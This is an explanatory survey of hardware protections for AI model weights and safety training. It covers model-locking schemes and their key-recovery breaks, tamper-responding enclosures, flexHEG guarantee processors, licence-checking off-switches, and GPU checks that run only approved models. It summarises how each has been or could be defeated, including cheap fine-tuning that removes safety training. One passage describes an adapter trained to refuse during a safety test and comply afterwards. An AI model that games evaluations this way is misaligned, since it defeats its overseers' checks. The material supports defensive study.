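Attackers need to extract the weights only once to copy them, so they could share the cost. If 100 buyers split a bill of $450,000 to $1.8 million, each would pay between $4,500 and $18,000, and anyone who received the file later might pay nothing. Li argues that the barrier would be a practical deterrent for specialised models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, but recommends additional protections for models that cost more than $50 million. That recommendation looks right even if extraction costs much more than $50,000, because a large company or a government could easily afford $1.8 million for a model it wanted.

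### Public weights and private ones

This barrier makes no difference for the HC1, because anyone can download the weights of its model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of reading them off the chip. The weights of GPT-oss 120B and the Llama models in Li's calculations are also available online.

An attacker who runs an altered copy of the model on other hardware would lose the chip's speed. If the HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200, then the H200 produces about 230 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone can read. Someone who wants answers to a few dangerous questions would hardly notice the slower speed. It would matter more to someone running a fraud operation with thousands of simultaneous conversations, who would have to rent more GPUs or find a way to load a harmful adapter onto the HC1.

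Built-in weights could do more to protect a private model than an open-weight one. Taalas has concentrated on open-weight models, but The Next Platform suggests that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI might order custom chips for their own models. A hacker who broke into a server over the network would then find no weights file to copy, unless the chip had an overlooked way to read the weights out, as the ProASIC3 did for its design. The thief would need to get a chip and take it to a laboratory, which would rule out many people who could steal a file.

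The developer would still have the original weights file, however, because it needs the file to train later versions and to order the chips. It would also have to share the weights with the companies that design and manufacture the hardware. A thief might find it easier to steal the file from one of these companies than to recover the weights from a chip.

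## Models that work only with a chip's key

The developer of a private model has to guard every copy of its weights, including any copy it sends to a chip manufacturer. With model locking, the developer alters the model so that it gives useful answers only on a chip that holds a secret key. The developer can then distribute the altered weights openly, because on other hardware they should produce answers little better than guesses.

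In some of these designs, the chip uses the key to correct a few steps of the calculation, without ever restoring the original weights. Correcting those steps is much less work than decrypting hundreds of gigabytes of weights every second.

### The Hardware Protected Neural Network

Chip designers developed logic locking, which adds key-controlled parts to a circuit so that a copied design malfunctions without the key. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) later applied the idea to AI with a design called the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN).

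A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that each add up their weighted inputs. In the networks that HPNN protects, a neuron passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. HPNN assigns some neurons one bit of the key each. If a neuron's bit is 1, the chip flips the sign of its total. A total of 3 becomes −3, so the neuron passes on zero instead of 3. The developer trains the model with these flips in place, so the weights depend on them.

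Without the key, accuracy fell by between 73.22% and 80.17%, depending on the network and the test data. Chakraborty and colleagues also reported that the lock withstood fine-tuning, in which a thief retrains the locked model to work without the key. That claim may be too strong. According to *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), the HPNN results showed that a thief with a tenth of the training data could reach 82.43% accuracy on one set of images and 78.53% on another. Those models would be worse than the originals but still useful.

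Alam and colleagues' own design encrypts every weight. They tested it on three image-recognition networks, the largest with about 1.25 million weights. With a wrong key, the networks did no better than random guessing, and fine-tuning with a tenth of the data did not help. But a thief with that data could discard the locked weights and train a new network, so the test mainly shows that encrypted weights are a poor starting point for training.

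HPNN also requires the developer to retrain the model for each new key, as Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*. With an expensive model, the developer would be tempted to give every customer the same key. They instead swap groups of weights in a finished model, which requires no retraining. With a 32-bit key, this reduced the accuracy of three image-recognition networks by between 16.96% and 61.64%.

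### Recovering the HPNN key

Four researchers at Northwestern University broke HPNN in 2024. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, recovered every bit of the key in every test. They didn't open a chip or measure its power use. They needed only the published weights and a working copy of the model that they could question, and any paying customer has both. These are their results for the longest key they tried on each network:

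| Network | Key length (bits) | Accuracy with the key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time to recover the key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small basic network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision Transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

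The flaw is that an attacker can work out the key in parts instead of guessing it all at once. Li and colleagues did this using one workstation with one graphics card. Better protection for the stored key would not have helped, because they never tried to read it from the hardware. They concluded that every similar lock they could foresee had the same weakness.

On the two larger networks, using the wrong key lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a thief would hardly have needed the right one. The 196 altered neurons are probably too few to matter in networks of that size. Chakraborty and colleagues reported much larger drops in accuracy.

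### Soft and hard locks

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues looked for locks that would work with chips already on sale. Their soft locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, and hard locks are meant to stop it from working there at all.

Soft locks exploit the different shortcuts that chips offer. Some chips save time by skipping weights that are zero, so developers "prune" a model by setting its least important weights to zero. Other chips are fast with weights rounded to a particular number format. To create a soft lock, the developer fine-tunes the model to work in the form that suits the authorised chip and fail in another form. The fine-tuning minimises

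L₁ + λ(ε − L₂)²,

where L₁ is the model's error in the authorised form and L₂ its error in the unauthorised one. The first term keeps the authorised version accurate. The second pushes the other version's error towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how much this counts.

The pruning lock worked well in the basic tests. An 18-layer ResNet was 93% accurate in the authorised form but only 10% accurate with a quarter of its weights pruned, which is no better than chance with ten kinds of image. The accuracy of BERT, a small language model, fell from 93% to 50% on a task with two possible answers. Locks based on number formats were less dependable. One meant to distinguish between two 8-bit formats mostly damaged the authorised version, whose accuracy fell from 88% to 47%.

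Clifford and colleagues then tried to remove the locks. Retraining restored most of the accuracy of image models locked against 50% pruning after about five passes through the data, but it worked less well against locks set at 5% and 25%. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation, also undid some locks. A thief could instead imitate the authorised chip in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights.

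For a hard lock, the developer derives a "fingerprint" from the authorised chip and uses it as a key to encrypt or shuffle the weights. Clifford and colleagues tested this on another 18-layer ResNet, which was 95.4% accurate with the right fingerprint and 10% accurate with any other. Unlocking took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model loaded and did not slow the model afterwards.

The strength of a hard lock depends on how difficult the fingerprint is to guess or reproduce. One fingerprint, the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions, has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At the speeds Clifford and colleagues measured, trying them all on the small test model would take between about 4 and 33 days of processor time, which an attacker could divide among many computers. NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 had the same clock fingerprint,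 so an attacker might instead buy a matching card.

Another fingerprint uses tiny rounding errors in the chip's arithmetic. These errors are the same on GPUs of the same model but change with the version of the AI software, so a routine update could lock out a legitimate customer.

### Keys from a chip's physical variation

Clifford and colleagues' strongest fingerprint comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns small manufacturing differences between chips into a key. When a chip powers up, each cell of its SRAM settles at 0 or 1, and these differences make many cells favour one value. The pattern is roughly the same each time but different on every chip. They cite earlier work that found such patterns in NVIDIA GPUs. They estimate an error rate of about 5%, and the chip can correct these errors mathematically. The pattern provides more than 256 bits, far too many to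 guess.

A PUF is useful in cheap devices because it lets them work without secure storage for the key. *RBNN* (2021), a design for small internet-connected devices, therefore uses an SRAM pattern, whereas HPNN relies on a securely stored key.

*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) describes using one memory array for both the key and the weights. Each cell stores a value as an electrical resistance, and random differences in how the cells switch provide the key. The paper reports that a chip reproduced its key every time and that different chips' keys differed in 47.78% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%. However, it demonstrates the model's arithmetic only on a 16-by-16 grid of cells, not on a complete network.

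PUFs protect the key better than the weights. In Singh and colleagues' design, the chip writes the decrypted weights back into its memory. Clifford and colleagues' hard locks also leave the unlocked weights in memory while the model runs, and the researchers don't try to protect them from someone with physical access to an authorised machine. They say that none of their locks provides security on its own.

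Giving each chip its own key also makes open distribution less convenient, because the developer has to prepare a different locked file for each customer's chip instead of publishing one for everybody.

### LLA: shuffling values inside a language model

The four researchers who broke HPNN later helped design a lock for large language models. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the lock on four Minitron models, each with about 4 to 8 billion weights.

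These models are transformers, the usual design for language models, which process text through a series of similar blocks. At one step in each block, the model multiplies thousands of intermediate values by a grid of weights. LLA rearranges the weights for this step in only one block. The chip uses its key to put the intermediate values into the matching order.

Suppose the values are 5, 2 and 7, and their weights are 1, 3 and 2. The correct result is 5×1 + 2×3 + 7×2 = 25. The developer publishes the weights in the order 2, 1, 3. An ordinary chip leaves the values in their original order and gets 5×2 + 2×1 + 7×3 = 33. A chip with the key first rearranges the values to 7, 5, 2 and gets 25.

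In matrix notation, let h be the row of values, W the grid of weights and K the secret rearrangement. The developer publishes KᵀW, where Kᵀ reverses K, and the chip calculates

(hK)(KᵀW) = hW.

Shuffling values at random would do little damage, because large models tolerate many small errors. A few unusually large values matter much more than the rest, so LLA selects the neurons that contribute most to them. If it just shuffled those neurons' values, an attacker could concentrate on putting the most important ones back. So before shuffling, LLA uses another reversible calculation to blend the selected values, which spreads their importance more evenly.

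With the correct key, the lock leaves the model's calculation unchanged. The four original models scored between 54.6% and 65.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get about 25%. Li and colleagues found that wrong keys made all four models unusable at every key length they tried, while wrong keys for an HPNN-style lock usually reduced performance only slightly. A key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the computation. The chip would also need a small switching circuit, which the researchers designed but did not build. They ran their tests in software on a single GPU.

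They also tried to recover the key, allowing up to two hours for each attempt. The best attempts restored at most 86% of the shuffled values to their places with the shortest keys, and at most 38% with the longest. On one of the same models, a similar attack recovered an entire HPNN-style key. Shuffling is an improvement over that kind of key, but two hours on one GPU is a weak test of a scheme that might protect a valuable model for years.

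The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that training a model around a wrong key can cost more than training one from scratch, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole protected block. In the smallest model, the two grids of weights on either side of the shuffle make up only about 1.4% of the total, so a replacement would probably cost much less than a new model.

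### Theft and safety training

All these researchers wanted to prevent theft or unauthorised use, not to preserve safety training. A good lock would still help somewhat against altered copies, because fine-tuning normally starts from a working model. A person without the right chip would have to defeat the lock before removing the safety training. The lock helps only if the developer has never released the model unlocked.

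Open distribution also makes a leaked key more damaging. A 7,168-bit key is 896 bytes, about the size of a short email. If every chip used the same key, one person could post it online and unlock the model for everyone who had downloaded the file. Giving each chip its own key would prevent this, but an attacker who unlocked one copy could still publish the working weights.

The lock does not restrict a legitimate customer in the same way, because the customer's chip already has the key. The model's safety training works normally if the customer runs the model as supplied, but if the customer changes the weights, the outcome depends on whether the chip will run the changed version.

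HPNN, Deep-Lock, LLA and the soft and hard locks do not check whether the weights have been changed. An HPNN chip flips the same signs whatever weights it receives, and an LLA chip reorders the values without comparing the weights to the developer's originals. Most of the weights in an LLA model are not scrambled, and the lock would keep working if a customer changed them or added an adapter. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can't run an unauthorised model on the chip. To preserve safety training, some other part of the hardware would have to block unauthorised models.

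The swapping method from Goldstein and colleagues comes closest to rejecting other models. They describe a "walled garden" in which the chip rearranges the weights of every model it loads, so a model not prepared for that chip would malfunction. They present the principle without a detailed chip design. The method might keep out an outsider's model, but it does not check whether someone has slightly altered an approved one.

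Other researchers have proposed actual checks. DeepAttest, from Chen, Fu and colleagues, uses a TEE to run only models whose weights carry a fingerprint specific to the device. This would preserve safety training only if fine-tuning invalidated the fingerprint and the check also covered adapters. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) propose protecting the integrity of an AI chip's memory as well as its confidentiality. A developer could use a lock to limit where the weights are useful and add such a check to limit what the customer's chip will run.

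## Sealed enclosures and chips that check what they run

A chip that checks which models it runs has to keep checking even when its owner opens the machine. Banks have a similar problem, because the employees who run their computers might try to steal the keys that protect customers' PINs. Many banks use a cryptographic coprocessor, a small separate computer that stores the keys and does the calculations that need them. The most secure coprocessors have a tamper-responding enclosure, which erases the keys when someone tries to break in.

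### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes how these enclosures developed. The first were metal boxes that cut the power when somebody opened the lid, so the memory lost its contents. Attackers could drill through the lid, so manufacturers added light sensors and later embedded the electronics in epoxy resin. Someone posing as a maintenance engineer could still get through the resin in a few minutes. Manufacturers then wound fine wire around the electronics, so that breaking in would cut the wire and erase the memory.

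The IBM 4758, a coprocessor that banks were using in 2001, had a plastic sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors, set in a chemically similar material. An attacker would have struggled to find the conductors and would probably have damaged one while removing the material. Memory below −20°C can hold its contents for many minutes without power, and X-rays cause a similar problem, so the 4758 also erased its keys if its sensors detected radiation or too low a temperature. Metal shielding and a power filter reduced the signals available for side-channel attacks. The Cambridge researchers knew of no successful physical attack on the 4758.

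The 4758 was the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. According to the requirements of the standard's second version, reproduced in DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 levels explained*, a level 4 device needs a complete protective envelope that is very likely to detect an intrusion from any direction. The device must erase its unencrypted keys as soon as an intrusion is detected, and it must stay secure in abnormal operating conditions. Under the standard, such devices are suitable for places with no physical protection, which would include an attacker's own building. Intel and AMD exclude that situation from what their TEEs protect against.

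Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four products at this level on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them. But they thought a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they found it difficult to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each further device.

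The certificates for the IBM 4770 and IBM 4769 both had an end date of 21 September 2026, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* gives the same date for moving all FIPS 140-2 certificates to historical status. The change is due to a newer version of the standard, so it is not evidence that anyone has broken the devices.

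### How the IBM 4758 lost its keys

The University of Cambridge researchers got keys out of a 4758 without breaking through its enclosure. The device was running IBM's software for cash machines, and they made that software export all the keys of the two main types it held. The attack needed an insider with one particular permission, about 20 minutes with the device, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computation.

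The software had followed its specification, but the specification allowed one person to do something that should have required several. IBM released a corrected version in February 2002 that divided the work between different people. Arnold (2002), in *Re: Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, replied for IBM that nobody had reported a real attack using the method.

This was a much better outcome for the manufacturer than Starbleed, because IBM could fix the flaw without replacing the hardware. The flaw is still a warning for AI devices, because an enclosure can't protect a secret that the software inside will output, and an AI chip has to accept far more varied software and data than a bank's coprocessor does.

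### An AI chip and a checking processor in one enclosure

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a sealed enclosure for AI chips. It would contain an AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. They credit the original idea to their co-author David Dalrymple, known as Davidad.

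The guarantee processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. It could check them against a set of rules, stop the AI chip from working if they broke a rule, and encrypt whatever left the enclosure. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase the secrets on both chips. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

The rules can be changed, and the parties setting up the device could give that power to the chip's owner or to a group of states. The guarantee processor could also require a software update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none arrived.

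Petrie and colleagues mainly wanted to help states verify agreements about AI, but their design could also preserve safety training. A developer could encrypt a model for one particular device, whose guarantee processor would run it only with the intended safeguards and never release the weights. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad suggests letting customers run a model but not fine-tune it. For a private model, this would prevent anyone from altering a copy of the weights or rewriting them in place, as long as the enclosure and its software remained secure. An attacker would also have to get through the enclosure before fitting the kind of memory interposer that defeated Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

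Putting the memory inside the enclosure also greatly reduces the amount of encryption needed, because only traffic that leaves the enclosure has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can do about 1.98 quadrillion simple operations a second and exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, so encrypting all of that traffic would take about 11% of the chip's capacity. Traffic to other GPUs over NVLink is about 0.9 terabytes a second, and encrypting only that would take about 3%.

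### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An AI chip's enclosure has to keep attackers out while allowing heat to escape. NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most published work on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smartcards.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to combine an enclosure with a cooler. A very thin enclosure that conducts heat well could fit between the chip and its cooler. Or the enclosure could contain the cooler, but then air or liquid has to cross the boundary. Air could pass through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, while radio sensors monitor the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled device could keep its own liquid in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop outside.

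Sealed enclosures are hard to repair because technicians shouldn't open them. Sealing a whole rack makes this worse. If 2% of GPUs failed each year (an invented figure), an enclosure with 72 GPUs would have a 77% chance of at least one failure in its first year. The manufacturer could include spare chips, but this works better when the chips connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's racks, than when they connect in a grid, as Google's AI chips do. In a grid, a failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. An attacker who breaks into a large enclosure also gains access to many chips at once.

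Sensors sometimes react to harmless events. In a large data centre with 10,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every hundred years would mean about two a week. If an alarm only erases keys, staff can inspect the device and load new keys, although O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare alarms could interrupt training. If an alarm destroys the chip, the owner would lose about a hundred expensive chips a year to false alarms. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms but let an attacker do more without being detected.

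The sensors also have to work when the machine is off, including during shipment, so they need a battery. A design without a battery could build a physically unclonable function into the enclosure wall, so that damage to the wall destroys the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can react within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would normally accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, and about 5% if regulations required it.

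### Licence checks throughout the chip

A flexHEG depends on one enclosure and usually one guarantee processor, so a flaw in either could be enough to free the AI chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, proposes spreading the protection across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control something the chip can't work without, such as part of its addition circuitry. Each block would require its own licence:

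1. When the chip powers up, the block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block shuts down the part of the chip it controls.

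The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in mask ROM, so the chip holds no secret for a side-channel attack to extract. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The design is meant to keep the cost of unlocking each chip high even after an attacker has broken the first one. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. With a focused ion beam machine, this would take thousands of precise edits, which the attacker would have to repeat on every chip. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, aiming to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Even without counting the cost of the first break,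 a cost of more than $100,000 per chip would exceed the project's budget. Petrie's more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks openly.

Someone who wants an unsafe model may need very few chips. A 16-gigabyte model fits on one data-centre GPU, so an attacker willing to pay $100,000 might need to unlock only that one. A criminal group might therefore be able to afford a cost per chip that rules out a large AI project.

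Class breaks are also still possible. Anyone who stole the issuer's secret key could license every chip for almost nothing, and a mistake in the block's design could be in every copy. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and putting several block designs on each chip. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the blocks benefit from redundancy but have no single protected boundary, while a flexHEG's guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. A chip could have both, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible extra defences.

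A licence of this kind controls whether a chip works but not which model it runs, so a licensed chip would still run a model whose safety training someone had removed. Petrie mentions licences for specific model weights only as a direction for future work.

### Running only approved models

A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, makes this the main purpose. A GPU would refuse to load any model without a certificate, much as a web browser warns users about a site that lacks one. The post acknowledges that engineers can verify that a website encrypts its data, but nobody can conclusively verify that a model is safe. It therefore suggests that the GPU check integrity instead, running the developer's original release and rejecting altered versions.

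Unlike the other protections, such a check could work against altered copies of open-weight models, because a copy is useless if no available chip will run it. But nearly every suitable chip would need the check, since an attacker needs only one without it.

Checking the signature is the easier part. A developer could divide a 16-gigabyte file into 16,000 pieces, compute a short fingerprint of each and sign the list of fingerprints. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, the list would be about half a megabyte. The chip could then check each piece against the list as it arrived and keep it in memory that the owner could not alter, such as memory inside a sealed enclosure.

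Deciding what to check is harder. A GPU multiplies grids of numbers in the same way for a weather forecast as for a chatbot, and nothing in the arithmetic marks a number as a weight. A check that applied only to files the user labelled as models would depend on the user's honesty, so the chip would also have to control which programs run. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to do this for other kinds of rule. The device could scan programs and try to classify them, require developers to declare their calculations in advance, or accept work only through an approved set of commands. The approved commands would probably be the most dependable option, but they would make a general-purpose chip much more limited.

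Training changes the weights at every step, so nobody can sign them in advance. People who train models would therefore need permission to run unsigned weights on their chips, and they could use that permission to remove safety training.

### Who would approve a changed model

A strict check would also block legitimate changes. Even rounding a model's weights to run it on a cheaper machine produces a new file that doesn't match the old signature. The post raises the question of how researchers and hobbyists would run harmless fine-tuned models if GPUs accepted only originals. It suggests limiting the rule to very capable models, but the chip would then need a way to measure how capable a model is.

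The original developer could approve changes, since it knows the model best, but it might be slow, go out of business or refuse versions that compete with its own products. A government or an independent laboratory could approve them instead, but it would need to test many variants, some trained on data that customers can't share.

A flexHEG could help with private data. Petrie and colleagues describe evaluations in which the device tests a model and reports only the result, so the customer would not have to reveal the weights. A customer's adapter could be signed if it passes an automatic test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. But they say that making such tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when someone has trained a model to mislead them. For example, an attacker could train an adapter to refuse during the test and comply afterwards.

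A valid signature would show only that an approver had accepted the weights. If a developer released a model with poor safety training, or none, the chip would still protect that version. Approvers would also need a way to withdraw a signature if they later found a model unsafe, and the withdrawal would have to reach every chip.

### Chips that people already own

None of these checks would automatically apply to the GPUs already in data centres, offices and homes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for governing open-weight models through hardware, accepts that full chip-level controls are not yet available for most hardware.

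Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the protection to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that the previous generation would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacement would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started at the beginning of 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034.

Even that is too optimistic for safety training. Old GPUs still work after they become too slow for the leading laboratories, and running an altered model takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Petrie and colleagues expect that some motivated people will always have access to chips outside the system.

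A software update could add the check to some older chips. The forum post proposes putting it in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and notes that new GPUs often need a recent version. But owners of older GPUs could keep the older software. Petrie and Aarne consider updates to a chip's firmware, which are harder to bypass because many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. However, a fault injection attack can defeat the signature check on chips without suitable defences. Someone who wanted to run altered models would also have little reason to install the update.

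### What engineers had built by late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated both flexHEG and embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some parts of these designs already exist in commercial products. Bank coprocessors have tamper-responding enclosures, though these devices are much smaller and cooler than AI chips, and NVIDIA's GPUs produce attestations.

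Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an AI chip's power use in detail. Power use could help reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) is a more recent study of that subject. Detecting that someone has fine-tuned a model is much harder than recognising a kind of work, because the original and the altered version do the same amount of arithmetic.

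Other groups have tested parts of the enclosure. Researchers have built an enclosure that detects intrusions by radio, but Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests used only metal probes. The conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported mixed results from attempts to destroy a GPU as a tamper response, with no tamper sensor connected.

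The forum post's author reported building a proof of concept for approved models with AMD's SEV-SNP TEE. The author thought the bigger obstacle was commercial, because NVIDIA has little incentive to restrict what its customers can run.

### Surveillance, backdoors and central control

A guarantee processor that can see everything entering and leaving a chip could also be a good surveillance device. O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies may fear for their trade secrets, and that regulators with too much information and power could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. Davidad responds by making privacy part of the definition of a flexHEG. The device must not help anyone spy covertly on its owner, whatever updates it later receives, and it must work on a machine that can receive data but can't send any. The embedded off-switch doesn't meet the second condition, because its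 blocks have to send out their random numbers. Petrie estimates this output at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that it may worry operators of isolated data centres.

A rule against spying, however well written, won't help if the manufacturer has hidden a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

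Publishing how an enclosure works also helps attackers. Petrie and Aarne note that little is public about how the current level 4 enclosures work, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy. The IBM 4758 is some evidence that secrecy isn't essential. Its physical protections were well documented, yet the Cambridge researchers knew of no way through them.

The objection to central control is harder to answer. Whoever issues the licences could switch off a rival's data centres, and losing every copy of the signing key would eventually disable all the chips. Petrie recommends storing backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop a data centre immediately. Davidad proposes that the authorities publish their rules and be able to permanently give up the power to impose certain other rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge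 "significant potential for abuse" and would require several major states to approve each rule.

Ansari doubts this would satisfy everyone. Many states would not accept others having the power to disable their chips, and nobody has worked out in detail how to share that power. Agreement among several governments also does little to help a researcher whose harmless model none of them wants to approve.

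Petrie and colleagues also argue that if states come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they will impose some kind of oversight anyway, and a flexHEG could make it more private. This argument is more convincing for a treaty about the largest data centres than for a rule about every GPU. They add that states could use flexHEGs only to verify claims, which would give governments no new power to stop anyone. A flexHEG used this way would let its owner run an altered model, but the owner couldn't then prove that the original was running.

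## How much cost a chip can add

Sealed enclosures and model checks would burden honest owners, so it matters how much they would cost attackers. The table gives the cheapest well-documented public break for each kind of protection. An asterisk marks a design with no finished hardware for outsiders to test.

| Design | What it protects | Cheapest public break | Equipment | Time once the method exists | Access needed | Reach | Can the maker fix it? |
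|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-end smartcard | Card keys | MIFARE Classic, 2008 | An ordinary PC | Hours at first, later seconds | Recorded radio signals | Class break | Only with new cards |
| Certified security chip | Login keys | EUCLEAK, 2024 | About €10,000 | Minutes with the device, then a day of calculation | The opened device | Class break, repeated on each device | In new devices, seldom in old ones |
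| FPGA bitstream | A circuit design | Starbleed, 2020 | A PC and a microcontroller board | 3 hours 42 minutes for a mid-sized chip | The programming port | Class break, repeated for each key | Only with new chips |
| Confidential computing | Code and data in use | Battering RAM (DDR4) and TEE.fail (DDR5), 2025 | Under €50 and under $1,000 | No reliable figure | The motherboard; for TEE.fail, also the operating system | Class break | Not with an update |
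| Built-in weights* | The weights | None; Li's estimate only | $450,000 to $1.8 million in laboratory rental | 3 to 6 months | One chip | All chips hold the same weights | Only with new chips |
| Key-locked model (HPNN) | The usefulness of published weights | Key recovery, 2024 | One workstation | Under 2 hours | The weights and a working copy to query | Class break | Only for future models |
| Key-locked model (LLA)* | The same | None; partial key recovery in its designers' tests | One GPU | Up to 2 hours per attempt | The locked weights | Unknown | Only for future models |
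| Sealed enclosure (IBM 4758) | Bank keys | Software flaw, 2001 | $995 | 20 minutes with the device, then two days | An insider with one permission | Class break | Yes, with new software |
| flexHEG* | Rules on what a chip runs | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Software yes, silicon no |

The equipment column leaves out labour, which is usually the larger expense. Ender and colleagues gave no price for Starbleed, but told The Hacker News (2020) that it needs no sophisticated tools. The row for built-in weights describes the chip that Li proposed, not Taalas's HC1.

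### What the breaks have in common

Design errors are often cheaper to exploit than physical defences are to defeat. The clearest example is the IBM 4758, which had a strong enclosure but flawed software. University of Cambridge researchers who attacked the software thought an amateur could repeat their attack. They warned that a dishonest bank manager would need only a teenager with $995 and some spare time.

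EUCLEAK is a counterexample. Infineon's mistake was in its software, yet Roche could detect it only by measuring the chip's faint electromagnetic emissions, and the project took two years. An error seems to be cheap to exploit when an attacker can reach it through the device's existing connections, such as a programming port or a memory slot. If the attacker has to measure the chip or cut into it, even a simple mistake can be expensive to find.

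This pattern is probably weaker than it looks in published research. University researchers have small budgets and look for attacks they can afford, while intelligence agencies and criminals seldom publish the expensive ones. Still, attackers will take the cheapest route available, so an expensive enclosure won't stop them if a design error gives them a cheap way around it.

Attacks also tend to take less time and money after the first one. Finding a MIFARE Classic key once took hours on advanced equipment but later took seconds on a PC, and the price of equipment for intercepting server memory fell from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM team published all the technical information needed to build its device, so later attackers don't have to design their own.

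Repeating a published attack can still be hard. Kondziela and the security company NCC Group had two weeks to reproduce EUCLEAK, and built their own probe because they couldn't get a commercial one in time. They captured the same signal as Roche but ran out of time before recovering a key. The measurement had become much cheaper, but the analysis was still difficult, even for professionals working from Roche's paper.

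The IBM 4758 is a stronger counterexample because attacking it became harder. Once a bank installed the corrected software, the published method stopped working and an attacker had to find another.

The third pattern is that an attacker who extracts a secret from one chip can use it to break the other chips that share it, as happens when all of a transport company's MIFARE Classic cards hold the same key.

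Separate keys don't always limit the damage, though. An attacker with one Intel processor's attestation key can vouch for machines that have no protection. The weights are also a secret shared across customers, because a developer would have to train many models to give each customer a different set.

### The cost of altering unprotected weights

Without hardware protection, weakening a model's safety training costs little. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) puts the cost at about $9 for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B and $25 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Both figures cover preparing the training data and training an adapter, but not the researchers' time.

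Lermen and colleagues had earlier undone the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). These projects show that the baseline cost of removing safety training is tiny compared with the cost of almost any hardware attack. They used different models and methods, so they don't show precisely how quickly that baseline cost has fallen.

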